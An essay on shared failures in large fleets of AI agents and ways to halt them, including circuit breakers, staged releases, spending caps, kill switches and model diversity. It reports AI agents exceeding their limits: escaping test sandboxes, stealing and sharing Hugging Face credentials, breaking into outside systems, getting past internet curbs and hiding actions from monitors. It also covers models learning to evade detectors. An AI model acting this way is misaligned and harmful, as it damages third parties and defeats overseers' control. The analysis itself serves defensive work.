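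The attack on Hugging Face partly supports this. Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), says the company recovered about 17,600 actions that the attackers took between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. That is fewer than three a minute, a pace that a small team of human intruders could match. The 27 June alert also gave OpenAI two weeks to stop its tests. There was enough time to intervene, and the attack succeeded because nobody used it.

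But slow steps can still add up to a quick attack. The agents went from running code in one small compartment of Hugging Face's systems to administrator control of several clusters of machines in under 13 hours, less time than many offices are closed each night, according to notes on an OpenAI talk in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026).

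A large population of copies can act quickly even if each copy is slow. If 100,000 copies each take a step every 30 seconds, together they take more than 3,000 steps a second. Anthropic's internal agents make 225 million decisions a week, and checking each one for ten seconds would take more than 15,000 people working 40 hours a week. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, told a central banking conference in June 2026 that having a person check everything agents do was "unlikely to be realistic", CNA reported. She was speaking about finance, where 52% of firms in one survey already used agents, though firms mostly gave them lower-risk operational tasks in trading.

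An agent's pace is also a poor guide to how fast the processes it starts will run. It may spend a minute writing a short program that then deletes thousands of files a second.

Agents also work for long periods with nobody watching. In the July incident, the single agent that served as the message board's main coordinator was handing out tasks on 9 July and still doing so on 11 July, according to METR. In OpenAI's analysis, agents that could work longer on their tasks were more likely to probe the limits of their test environment and join the board. OpenAI had given some of these agents far larger budgets than its customers can buy, so most commercial agents probably run for less time, but one that runs overnight still has hours to go wrong before anyone checks on it.

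Slow steps give no protection when a single action does the damage. At 04:38 on 11 July, one of Hugging Face's servers opened a malicious file and returned the credentials stored on the server. By 05:04, credentials taken from the company were on the message board, where hundreds of other agents could use them. Someone who noticed the first theft at once would have had 26 minutes to cancel the credentials before the rest of the agents could see them. Hugging Face eventually cancelled its stolen credentials, but by then agents had also downloaded four collections of its private source code, which cancelling the credentials could not undo.

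## Circuit breakers, staged releases and other ways to stop a population

When a failure moves too fast for people to decide what to do, they can decide beforehand and have a computer act. In response to the crash of October 1987, US stock exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices fall too far. Real crises have tested these rules several times, so there is better evidence about them than about any stopping rule for AI.

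### Halting a market

US exchanges stop trading in a single share when its price moves too quickly. They take its average price over the last five minutes and, for most large companies, forbid trades more than 5% above or below it. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 index from the previous day's close halts all share trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall halts it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Futures exchanges also use much shorter pauses, such as the five-second one in the Flash Crash.

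A share that loses 1% every five minutes is down 11% after an hour without reaching the edge of its band, because the band moves down with the price. The market-wide rule would catch such a slide in the whole index because it measures from a fixed point. An alarm on a population of AI agents also needs a fixed point. If it compares this hour's refunds only with last hour's, it will miss an error that grows slowly.

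As the pandemic spread in March 2020, 7% falls in the S&P 500 halted US share trading on four days. The index never fell 13%, the threshold for a second halt, though it closed 12% down on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended, and found little sign that traders had rushed to sell before them. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because on three of the four days the index had fallen 7% within about five minutes of opening, leaving traders little time to see the halt coming.

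China's experience was much worse. On 4 January 2016 it began halting trading for 15 minutes whenever the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved by 5%, and closing the market early at 7%. The index fell past both limits that day. On 7 January it fell 5% within a quarter of an hour, and only about two minutes after trading resumed it was down 7%. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

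Economists call this the magnet effect. An investor who planned to sell in the afternoon, and sees the index down 5% with the market due to close if it falls 7%, has to sell now or wait until tomorrow. Other investors can work this out too, so the limit attracts the sales that trigger it. The gap between China's limits was only two percentage points, compared with six in the United States. American exchanges moved their limits further apart in 1998, after the Dow Jones index fell through both, then set at about 4.5% and 7%, on one afternoon in October 1997. The narrow gap may not explain everything in China, where investors were also worried about a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

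Pauses in single shares can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015 US exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. A fund is hard to price while some of the shares it holds are not trading, so some buyers stayed away. The prices of some funds then fell far below the value of their holdings.

AI models could also learn to evade a stopping rule. If a model loses reward in training whenever a detector ends its task, it may learn to avoid detection instead of the forbidden act. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes software that detects attempts to escape a test environment, and reports that the company modified the version used in training to avoid encouraging evasion.

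### Releasing a change in stages

In a staged release, the owner sends a change to a small group of systems, waits, and compares them with the rest. If the first group does worse, software can restore the old version automatically.

The first group to receive an update has to be large enough to reveal a change in the failure rate. If 1% of tasks normally go wrong, 10,000 copies doing one task each will produce about 100 failures, give or take 10. An update that raises the rate to 1.5% would produce about 150, a clear increase. Among 100 copies, the expected number would rise from 1 to 1.5, too small a change to distinguish from chance. Starting with a small share of the copies also limits the damage. If the update makes copies delete their files, releasing it first to 10,000 of a million copies exposes only 1% of them.

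Staged release works for flaws that appear soon and in each copy separately, as the CrowdStrike fault did. It misses flaws that appear only on a certain date, such as an expired certificate, and flaws that matter only when many copies share them. If Germany had applied its 50.2-hertz rule to 3,000 solar systems first, those systems could have shed about 30 megawatts at once, or 1% of the grid's automatic reserve, and the trial would have looked like a success.

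Flaws that spread between copies are especially easy to miss. For example, an update might make agents so gullible that, if every agent had it, each misled agent would mislead five others an hour. Staff might take an hour on average to correct each one. During a staged release, most messages go to agents that still run the old version and are not fooled, so each misled agent misleads fewer others.

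| Share of agents updated | Others misled by each misled agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 | fault dies out |
| 10% | 0.5 | fault dies out |
| 25% | 1.25 | number doubles every 2.8 hours |
| 50% | 2.5 | number doubles every 28 minutes |
| 100% | 5 | number doubles every 10 minutes |

The outbreak does not show in the early stages. Even with 25% of agents updated, an owner who waited only an hour might see nothing unusual. It would be better to update every agent in one organisation whose agents mostly deal with one another, because a few hundred of them would then behave as the whole population would later. But that organisation would take all the risk, and its work may not resemble anyone else's.

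A staged release can also fail if the first group is less separate from the rest than it seems. On 9 July 2025 OpenAI deployed a faulty code change to a cluster of machines that mainly managed low-priority work but also managed some work that customers relied on, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025). Engineers quickly reversed the change, but gpt-4.1-mini customers had problems for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search function had problems for about 35.

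Automatically reverting to an earlier version requires a measurement that gets worse when the flaw is present. Users liked GPT-4o's flattery, so a rule based on their ratings would have kept it. The owner also needs a working copy of the earlier version. Anthropic had such a copy in February 2026, when a model in training began addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier point. Reverting the model does not recover files that its copies have already deleted.

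### Limits on each agent

Owners can also set standing limits on how many actions each agent takes per minute, how much it can spend, and which files, accounts and machines it can use. These limits work well against one faulty agent but much less well against a flaw that many copies share.

A company might run 100,000 purchasing agents, each with a limit of $500 a day. If one agent in 10,000 malfunctions and spends everything it can, the company loses $5,000. If a shared flaw makes all of them do the same, it loses $50 million without any agent breaking its limit. Access adds up in the same way. If 10,000 agents can each open one customer's file, together they can leak 10,000 files. Agents may also share access, as OpenAI's did when they posted stolen credentials on their message board. If agents can start other agents, each with its own spending limit, their total spending has no limit.

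The company therefore needs a limit on total spending. If its agents normally spend $300,000 a day, a cap of $1 million would rarely get in the way and would reduce the worst loss fifty-fold. But every agent then has to check the same counter before it spends, so a failure of that counter can stop them all. Google's Service Control, a system of this kind, crashed in every region in June 2025. As a compromise, the company can divide the agents into 100 groups and give each group its own counter and a $10,000 limit. The total still can't pass $1 million, and a broken counter stops only 1,000 agents, though a busy group may run out of money while others have plenty.

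A limit that queues actions can cause a different problem if the queued actions are released all at once. A scheduling system at OpenAI once ran a large batch of queued infrastructure actions simultaneously, which reduced capacity for models including GPT-4.1 and o3 for about 30 minutes.

When agents belong to many companies, no single company can cap their total purchases. The model's developer can limit how many requests the model answers, but may not know what the agents are buying.

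### What regulators have proposed

Financial regulators have begun to discuss a stop that would cover agents with many owners. In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June, Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of a kill switch, or something like a circuit breaker, that could restrict or halt trading across a whole market if malfunctioning AI models set off a crash. She offered this as a question for research, along with whether designers could build public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

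The Bank of England is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on ways to simulate markets full of AI agents. They want to know which features of an agent's design cause herding, in which many traders make the same trade at once. In April the Bank of England rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

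On 10 June the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. According to CNA, it called for tighter safeguards on agents, which it said pose a distinct challenge to human oversight. The consultation is not binding, and no market-wide kill switch for AI appears to have become law since.

Since 2018 the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders immediately, and Britain kept the rule after leaving. The rule covers firms whose algorithm is an AI model, but it works one firm at a time. Breeden's suggestion would need someone able to stop many firms together. That person would also have to know which firms used the faulty model, which trading records don't show. Otherwise they would have to stop every firm.

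In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut down every copy they controlled. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

### Companies that stopped their own models

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each halted large parts of their own work after an incident. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July about the attack on Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 23 July, the day the review began, Anthropic found signs that Claude models might have reached the internet, so it stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which models had broken into real organisations' systems.

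The halt came about three months after the earliest incidents, which dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. In all three cases, the tests ran in an outside company's environment that had internet access by mistake, although the instructions told Claude it had none.

Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error, for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed its cyber evaluations and most of the training, but was keeping some high-risk environments closed until staff could review them or the detection software improved. In April, without an outside incident to prompt it, Anthropic had frozen all changes to its environments for about a month after its checks fell behind the number of new ones. It found problems in more than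 10% of them.

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by stopping its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. It then restored these abilities one workload at a time. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The software that now monitors its models uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

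These measures did not prevent another escape. On 20 September, an agent in a training run was trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues. It was supposed to work offline, but found that the service its computer used to look up internet addresses could reach the outside world. It used this service to question a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

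The monitor raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent made contact, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later (Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*). The run did not stop automatically as it should have, which left staff unsure whether it was meant to stop. They ended it by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This was the company's second pause since the attack, and Kahn noted that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face incident had proved insufficient (*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, 2026).

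Stopping only the run in which an agent had asked a chatbot some questions would have left others exposed, because the flaw was in shared network controls and affected any run that relied on them. After stopping everything, OpenAI found that other agents had reached outside services by the same route, and that its monitors had underrated the severity of some of those cases.

OpenAI paused training for 11 days by its own count (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments. They found new ways to do so, which OpenAI fixed. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It did not resume training the model from the September incident.

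An automatic stop that relies on a monitor can fail if agents can hide their actions from that monitor. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

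In November OpenAI introduced a central off switch called Control Room. A model in its research systems needs Control Room's permission before producing each answer, and staff or a monitoring model can withdraw that permission. The stop takes effect within 35 seconds, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The 35 seconds start only once staff or the monitor decide to stop. If 100,000 copies were each taking two harmful actions a minute, they could still take about 117,000 in that time. The larger benefit is probably avoiding the confusion of September, when two and a half hours passed after a person had seen the alert.

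If Control Room fails, it blocks every request from the most advanced research models until it recovers. OpenAI was about to extend this to the rest of its research. Google made the opposite choice for its quota checks, which "fail open". Blocking requests makes sense where halting research for a day would do less harm than running models for a day with no way to stop them.

### What a stop costs

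A stop removes every copy at once, so it is itself a common-cause failure for the people who depend on them. On 16 September 2024, a faulty OpenAI rule for filtering out harmful web traffic blocked every request from other companies' software to its models for 11 minutes (OpenAI's *API requests, logins, and account creations failing* (2024)). Nothing was wrong with the customers' agents, but they lost the service as completely as if the models had failed.

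A deliberate stop can last much longer. On 12 June 2026 the White House ordered a ban on foreign nationals using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching both off for all users. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, arguing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Security teams had been using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own systems. The executives had a commercial interest in getting the models back, but their point applies to any defensive use of AI, because a stop doesn't affect attackers who use other tools.

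An operator can decide whether to stop the copies by comparing the cost of stopping with the cost of letting a real failure continue. If stopping costs $1 million and letting a real failure continue costs $50 million, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real failure is above 1 in 50. But an operator who stops right at that threshold would be wrong 49 times out of 50, and might soon lose permission to stop anything. If hospitals and payroll offices come to depend on the copies, so that stopping them costs $20 million, the threshold rises to 40%, unless the possible harm has grown as well.

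Stopping a model is much less disruptive before anyone relies on it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company does this when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's September pause also seems to have mainly affected its own research, since the Tribune quoted the company as resuming "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models.

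### Stopping, slowing and falling back

Slowing the copies is less disruptive than stopping them and can start on weaker evidence. Those 100,000 faulty copies would take 12 million harmful actions in an hour. At a tenth of their speed they would take 1.2 million, and the useful work would continue slowly. Slowing can also stop errors from spreading between agents. If each misled agent misleads five others before someone corrects it, running at a tenth of the speed reduces that to an average of 0.5, and the outbreak dies out. Slowing helps little when a single action causes the harm, such as sending a private file to a stranger.

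A full stop is better in that case, provided that a stopped copy is harmless. A halted trading program usually is, although it may leave its owner holding unwanted shares. A robotaxi halted in a traffic lane may be a hazard. An owner could slow all the copies as soon as an alarm sounds, then stop them if nobody explains the alarm within a few minutes. A false alarm would then cause little disruption, so the alarm could be more sensitive.

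Falling back to a simpler system keeps the most important work going. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI fairly quickly gave its researchers a more limited and secure way for models to run code. Breeden asked whether finance needs something similar, such as letting one bank take over another's basic functions, as Ukraine's Power Banking programme has done since 2022. She also asked whether key firms should keep completely separate backup systems.

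A fallback needs enough capacity for everyone to use it at once. A clinic with four receptionists can't take all the calls that its AI agents used to answer, but it could take the urgent ones if someone had decided in advance which ones those were. The receptionists would also need regular practice.

Restarting needs as much care as stopping. Copies that all resume together can overload whatever they depend on, as Amazon's servers did in October 2025, so owners should bring them back in groups, with random delays. A fallback agent that runs on the same model will have the same flaw as the copies it replaces.

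## Whether mixing different models helps

An owner who wants protection from a flaw shared by every copy of a model needs to use a different system alongside it, perhaps another company's model or an ordinary program that checks the work against fixed rules. Security specialists argued over much the same choice twenty years ago, when so many computers ran Windows.

### The argument over Windows

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) pointed out in *CyberInsecurity* that spare computers protect an organisation against random failures of single machines but not against an attack that works on all of them, which only a different kind of system would survive. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in government. Buyers would not create such a mix themselves, because each gained by using what everyone else used.

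Carroll (2003), in *CCIA Microsoft report*, replied that the savings from standardising could outweigh the risk. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, conceded much of this, although he was one of the seven who had signed the 2003 paper Carroll was answering. He thought that one system secured by experts was far safer than two run by people who knew each less well. He also accepted that computers with the same operating system differ in their firewalls, settings and other software. The Storm worm had reached at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims.

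Randal Picker, a law professor at the University of Chicago, preferred isolating computers to diversifying their software. He noted that another computer is cheap to make and another operating system very expensive, so ten disconnected Windows machines would cost far less than ten connected machines with different systems (Picker 2004, in *Cyber Security*). Isolation suits a power station better than a shop, whose purchasing agent would be useless if it couldn't contact suppliers.

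Picker also looked at American cotton, the favourite example of a monoculture. While the boll weevil spread across the cotton belt between 1892 and 1922, the harvested area grew from about 19 million acres to 31 million. Farmers had switched to earlier-flowering varieties and moved to drier land. He asked whether diversity has to exist before a threat arrives or whether people can produce it when they need it. Cotton farmers had years to adapt, but the owner of a fast-moving population of agents may have only minutes, so a second model would have to be working already.

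Both camps had interests in the outcome. The trade association that published the 2003 paper included competitors of Microsoft, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* (2003), and Geer lost his job at a security company over the paper. Microsoft helped fund a university programme that supported Picker's research. After the CrowdStrike outage, Plato's *Software Monocultures*, a consultant's opinion piece, again defended standardising on one product. The argument for standardising is stronger for AI than it was for Windows, because the owner of a fleet can send one repair to every copy within days, as Waymo did.

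### How harm grows with the number failing

Which side is right depends on what a large failure costs compared with many small ones. Take the earlier population of a million copies, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day. Either about 100 fail every day, or all million fail together once in 10,000 days. Suppose that k copies failing at once do harm equal to k^a. If a is 1, the two populations do the same harm in the long run. Otherwise, the harm from failing together, divided by the harm from failing separately, is about

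p^(1 − a)

where p is each copy's chance of failing. With a = 2, failing together is 10,000 times worse. With a = ½, it is 100 times better.

Harm to patients can grow faster than the number of hospitals whose systems fail. Suppose ten hospitals in a region each depend on an AI system to admit emergency patients, and each system fails on 1% of days. A hospital whose system is down has to send its 20 emergency patients elsewhere, and each working hospital can take five extra. The region can then cope with two failures a day but not three. Assume that hospitals using the same model always fail together, and that different models fail independently.

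| Models in use, shared equally | Patients left without a hospital, per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 730 |
| 2 | about 550 |
| 5 | about 18 |
| 10 | about 1 |

The number of hospital failures averages 36.5 a year in every row. Using two models helps little, because when half the hospitals go down, the rest can't absorb nearly that much. A 50% cap would therefore also help little in this example. Picker complained that Geer and colleagues had simply asserted that cap. Schneier made the same criticism in general terms, writing that "two is little better than one". The useful limit in this example is 20%, the share that the other hospitals can cover.

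The gain also disappears if the hospitals can't replace one another. If patients couldn't travel, 730 would go without care in every row. The gain shrinks quickly if the models share weaknesses. If a tenth of each model's failures came from causes that hit all the models at once, five models would leave about 88 patients a year without a hospital instead of 18.

Suppose a firm has ten offices, and each loses a day's work to a software flaw once a month. Finding and repairing a flaw costs $20,000, however many offices it affects. If all ten offices use one model and the same flaw strikes them together, the firm pays for one repair a month. If each office has its own model, the firm pays for ten, or $200,000. The offices lose the same number of days either way, so the firm is better off with one model if it can survive a day with every office idle.

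Using one model can also be safer than mixing models when a single failure is enough to do the damage. Suppose agents on two models can all open the same confidential file, and each model has a 5% chance a year of a flaw that would let a thief reach it. If the flaws are independent, the chance that a thief could reach the file is 9.75%, nearly double the chance with one model. But if the file can be released only when both models approve, the thief needs a flaw in both, and the chance falls to 0.25%, far below the 5% with one model.

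### A better algorithm that leaves everyone worse off

The discussion so far has assumed that the average failure rate stays the same. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing one algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions, even when the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces and conditions are normal.

In their example, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates. A candidate is worth the same to either firm, but neither knows how much. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own interviewers or with an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order. Each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates always accept.

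If both firms use the algorithm, whichever hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own interviewers may spot someone the algorithm wrongly marked down. The result needs two assumptions. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be worth more on average than the second on that list. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival ranks less accurately, because the rival then leaves better people behind.

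Under these conditions, however accurate the interviewers are, there is some algorithm more accurate than they are that each firm will choose whatever the other does, although both would hire better people if neither used it. In an invented example based on one of the paper's ranking models, three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. The interviewers rank the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

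| | Rival uses interviewers | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses interviewers | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

The algorithm gives each firm a better hire whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it and end up with 6.18 each instead of 6.21.

The loss here is tiny, and the losses in the paper's numerical examples are modest. In one, the two firms together do about 4% worse. In another, with three firms, each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The loss also doesn't always occur. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference. With fifteen candidates and a certain kind of error, the second firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival. Both firms benefit if the algorithm is much better than the interviewers.

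In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show that, for any number of firms and sources of advice, the best arrangement is worth at most twice what the firms achieve when each chooses for itself. The proof assumes that every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If a source breaks this rule badly enough, the loss has no limit, and a shared flaw can break it. For example, a model that reads a foreign degree as no degree at all will consistently rank better candidates with foreign degrees below weaker ones with domestic degrees. The result therefore covers random errors better than blind spots.

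### Different brands with the same weaknesses

Buying from two suppliers is an unreliable way to get variety. Ghanem notes that IEEE 1012, a widely used standard for checking software, treats a reviewer as independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still rent the same model. Two different models may be built from the same base model or trained on the same public code. They may also depend on a common service, as seven of Google's Gemini models did when their safety filter failed.

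In one study that Ghanem cites, nine models wrote about 331,000 C programs. At least 62% of the programs had a security weakness, and the models made broadly the same errors. In another, researchers had twelve models solve 224 programming problems and vote in groups of five. Voting improved results less than half as much as it would have if the models' errors had been independent.

The problem is worst when models review code written by models with the same training. Suppose public code is full of database queries that paste in whatever a user types, which lets attackers insert commands. A model trained on this code will tend to write such queries because they are common, and a reviewing model with the same training will tend to pass them for the same reason. If the model also writes the tests, they will confirm that the program does what the model expected, which may not be what the customer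 wanted. Other researchers have found that models asked to grade answers recognise their own and score them more generously than people do.

A fixed rule doesn't have this weakness. For agents that pay refunds, a few lines of code could reject any refund larger than the original purchase, whichever model proposed it and however persuasive the customer's message was. Programmers have stronger checks of the same kind, such as tools that halt a program when it reads memory it shouldn't. Each check catches only the faults its authors thought of. For example, the refund rule would let through a thousand small refunds to customers who weren't owed them.

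Rules can also share a mistaken assumption with the thing they check. CrowdStrike's validator was ordinary code, and it passed the faulty file because it relied on the same assumption. Ghanem adds that no checker will catch a mistake in the specification. If the specification omits a refund deadline, a refund paid ten years later breaks no rule. He leaves it to whoever owns the requirements to judge whether the specification is right.

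### Measuring independence

A company can use the ratio that Ghanem proposed to choose a checker for a particular writing model. Suppose its engineers plant 200 flaws in programs and also collect 200 flaws that the writing model produced by itself. They give both sets to two candidate checkers:

| | Planted flaws missed | Writer's own flaws missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker A | 15% | 45% | 3 |
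| Checker B | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |

The company should choose B because it will catch more of the mistakes that this writer makes, even though A does much better on the planted flaws and is the stronger checker in general. A ratio near 1 doesn't by itself show that a checker is good, since one that misses everything would score exactly 1.

Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each type of flaw and recalculating it whenever either model changes. He also suggests keeping the test cases secret and replacing them regularly, so that attackers can't learn what the checkers miss. Collecting the writer's own flaws is harder, because someone has to find them first. A flaw that every available tool and person overlooks will never enter the set, so the measured ratio is probably too low.

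The same test can be run on people. Ghanem argues that reviewers should write down their own judgement before seeing the model's verdict, because reading the verdict first may lead them to adopt the model's assumptions. He presents this as a hypothesis to test, though experiments on how people rely on AI advice suggest the same.

Comparing models before buying can help identify pairs that share fewer errors. Tieman and Markou used their compression method to sort pairs of models by how differently they wrote. The tendency to give the same wrong answer, beyond what chance would produce, was about half as strong in the most different pairs (0.086) as in the most similar (0.167). Careful selection among the models they tested would therefore still leave much of the problem.

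### Varying the settings of one model

Owners can also keep one model and vary what surrounds it. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) mentions a similar suggestion from critics of Windows, that one popular product could come in several "strains" so that a worm would affect only some of them. In 2006 Microsoft announced something close to this for Windows Vista, which prompted Geer to claim "total vindication" in eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Customers still ran a single operating system, but Vista placed parts of each program at memory positions that varied from one computer to the next, so an attack that relied on a fixed position would usually fail.

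The easiest things to vary among AI agents are thresholds and timing. Giving each agent a random delay or a slightly different limit takes a few lines of code. Adding a second model requires separate instructions, separate tests and staff who know how it behaves, and every update to either model means testing again. Varying settings has also worked well where people have tried it. Spreading the cut-off frequencies removed the danger from Germany's solar systems, and in Kohli's simulated market, varying the risk settings helped far more than mixing models from different AI companies.

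Varying when the agents act works if each agent's action would be sensible on its own. For example, one solar power system switching off when the grid frequency reaches 50.2 hertz does no harm. Random delays would not stop several thousand purchasing agents from accepting a price with a misplaced decimal point, because that action is wrong even for a single agent. Wording each agent's instructions differently might change some of their judgements, though the evidence is mixed.

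A second model is worth its cost mainly as protection against errors of judgement that a fixed rule can't catch. An owner could send only 5% of tasks to both models, which would raise running costs by roughly 5% if their prices are similar. This would keep the second model ready as a fallback, and a sudden rise in disagreement between the two would be an early sign that one of them had gone wrong. Comparing them would not reveal a flaw they share, so the owner would still have to choose the second model by measuring how often it repeats the first one's mistakes.
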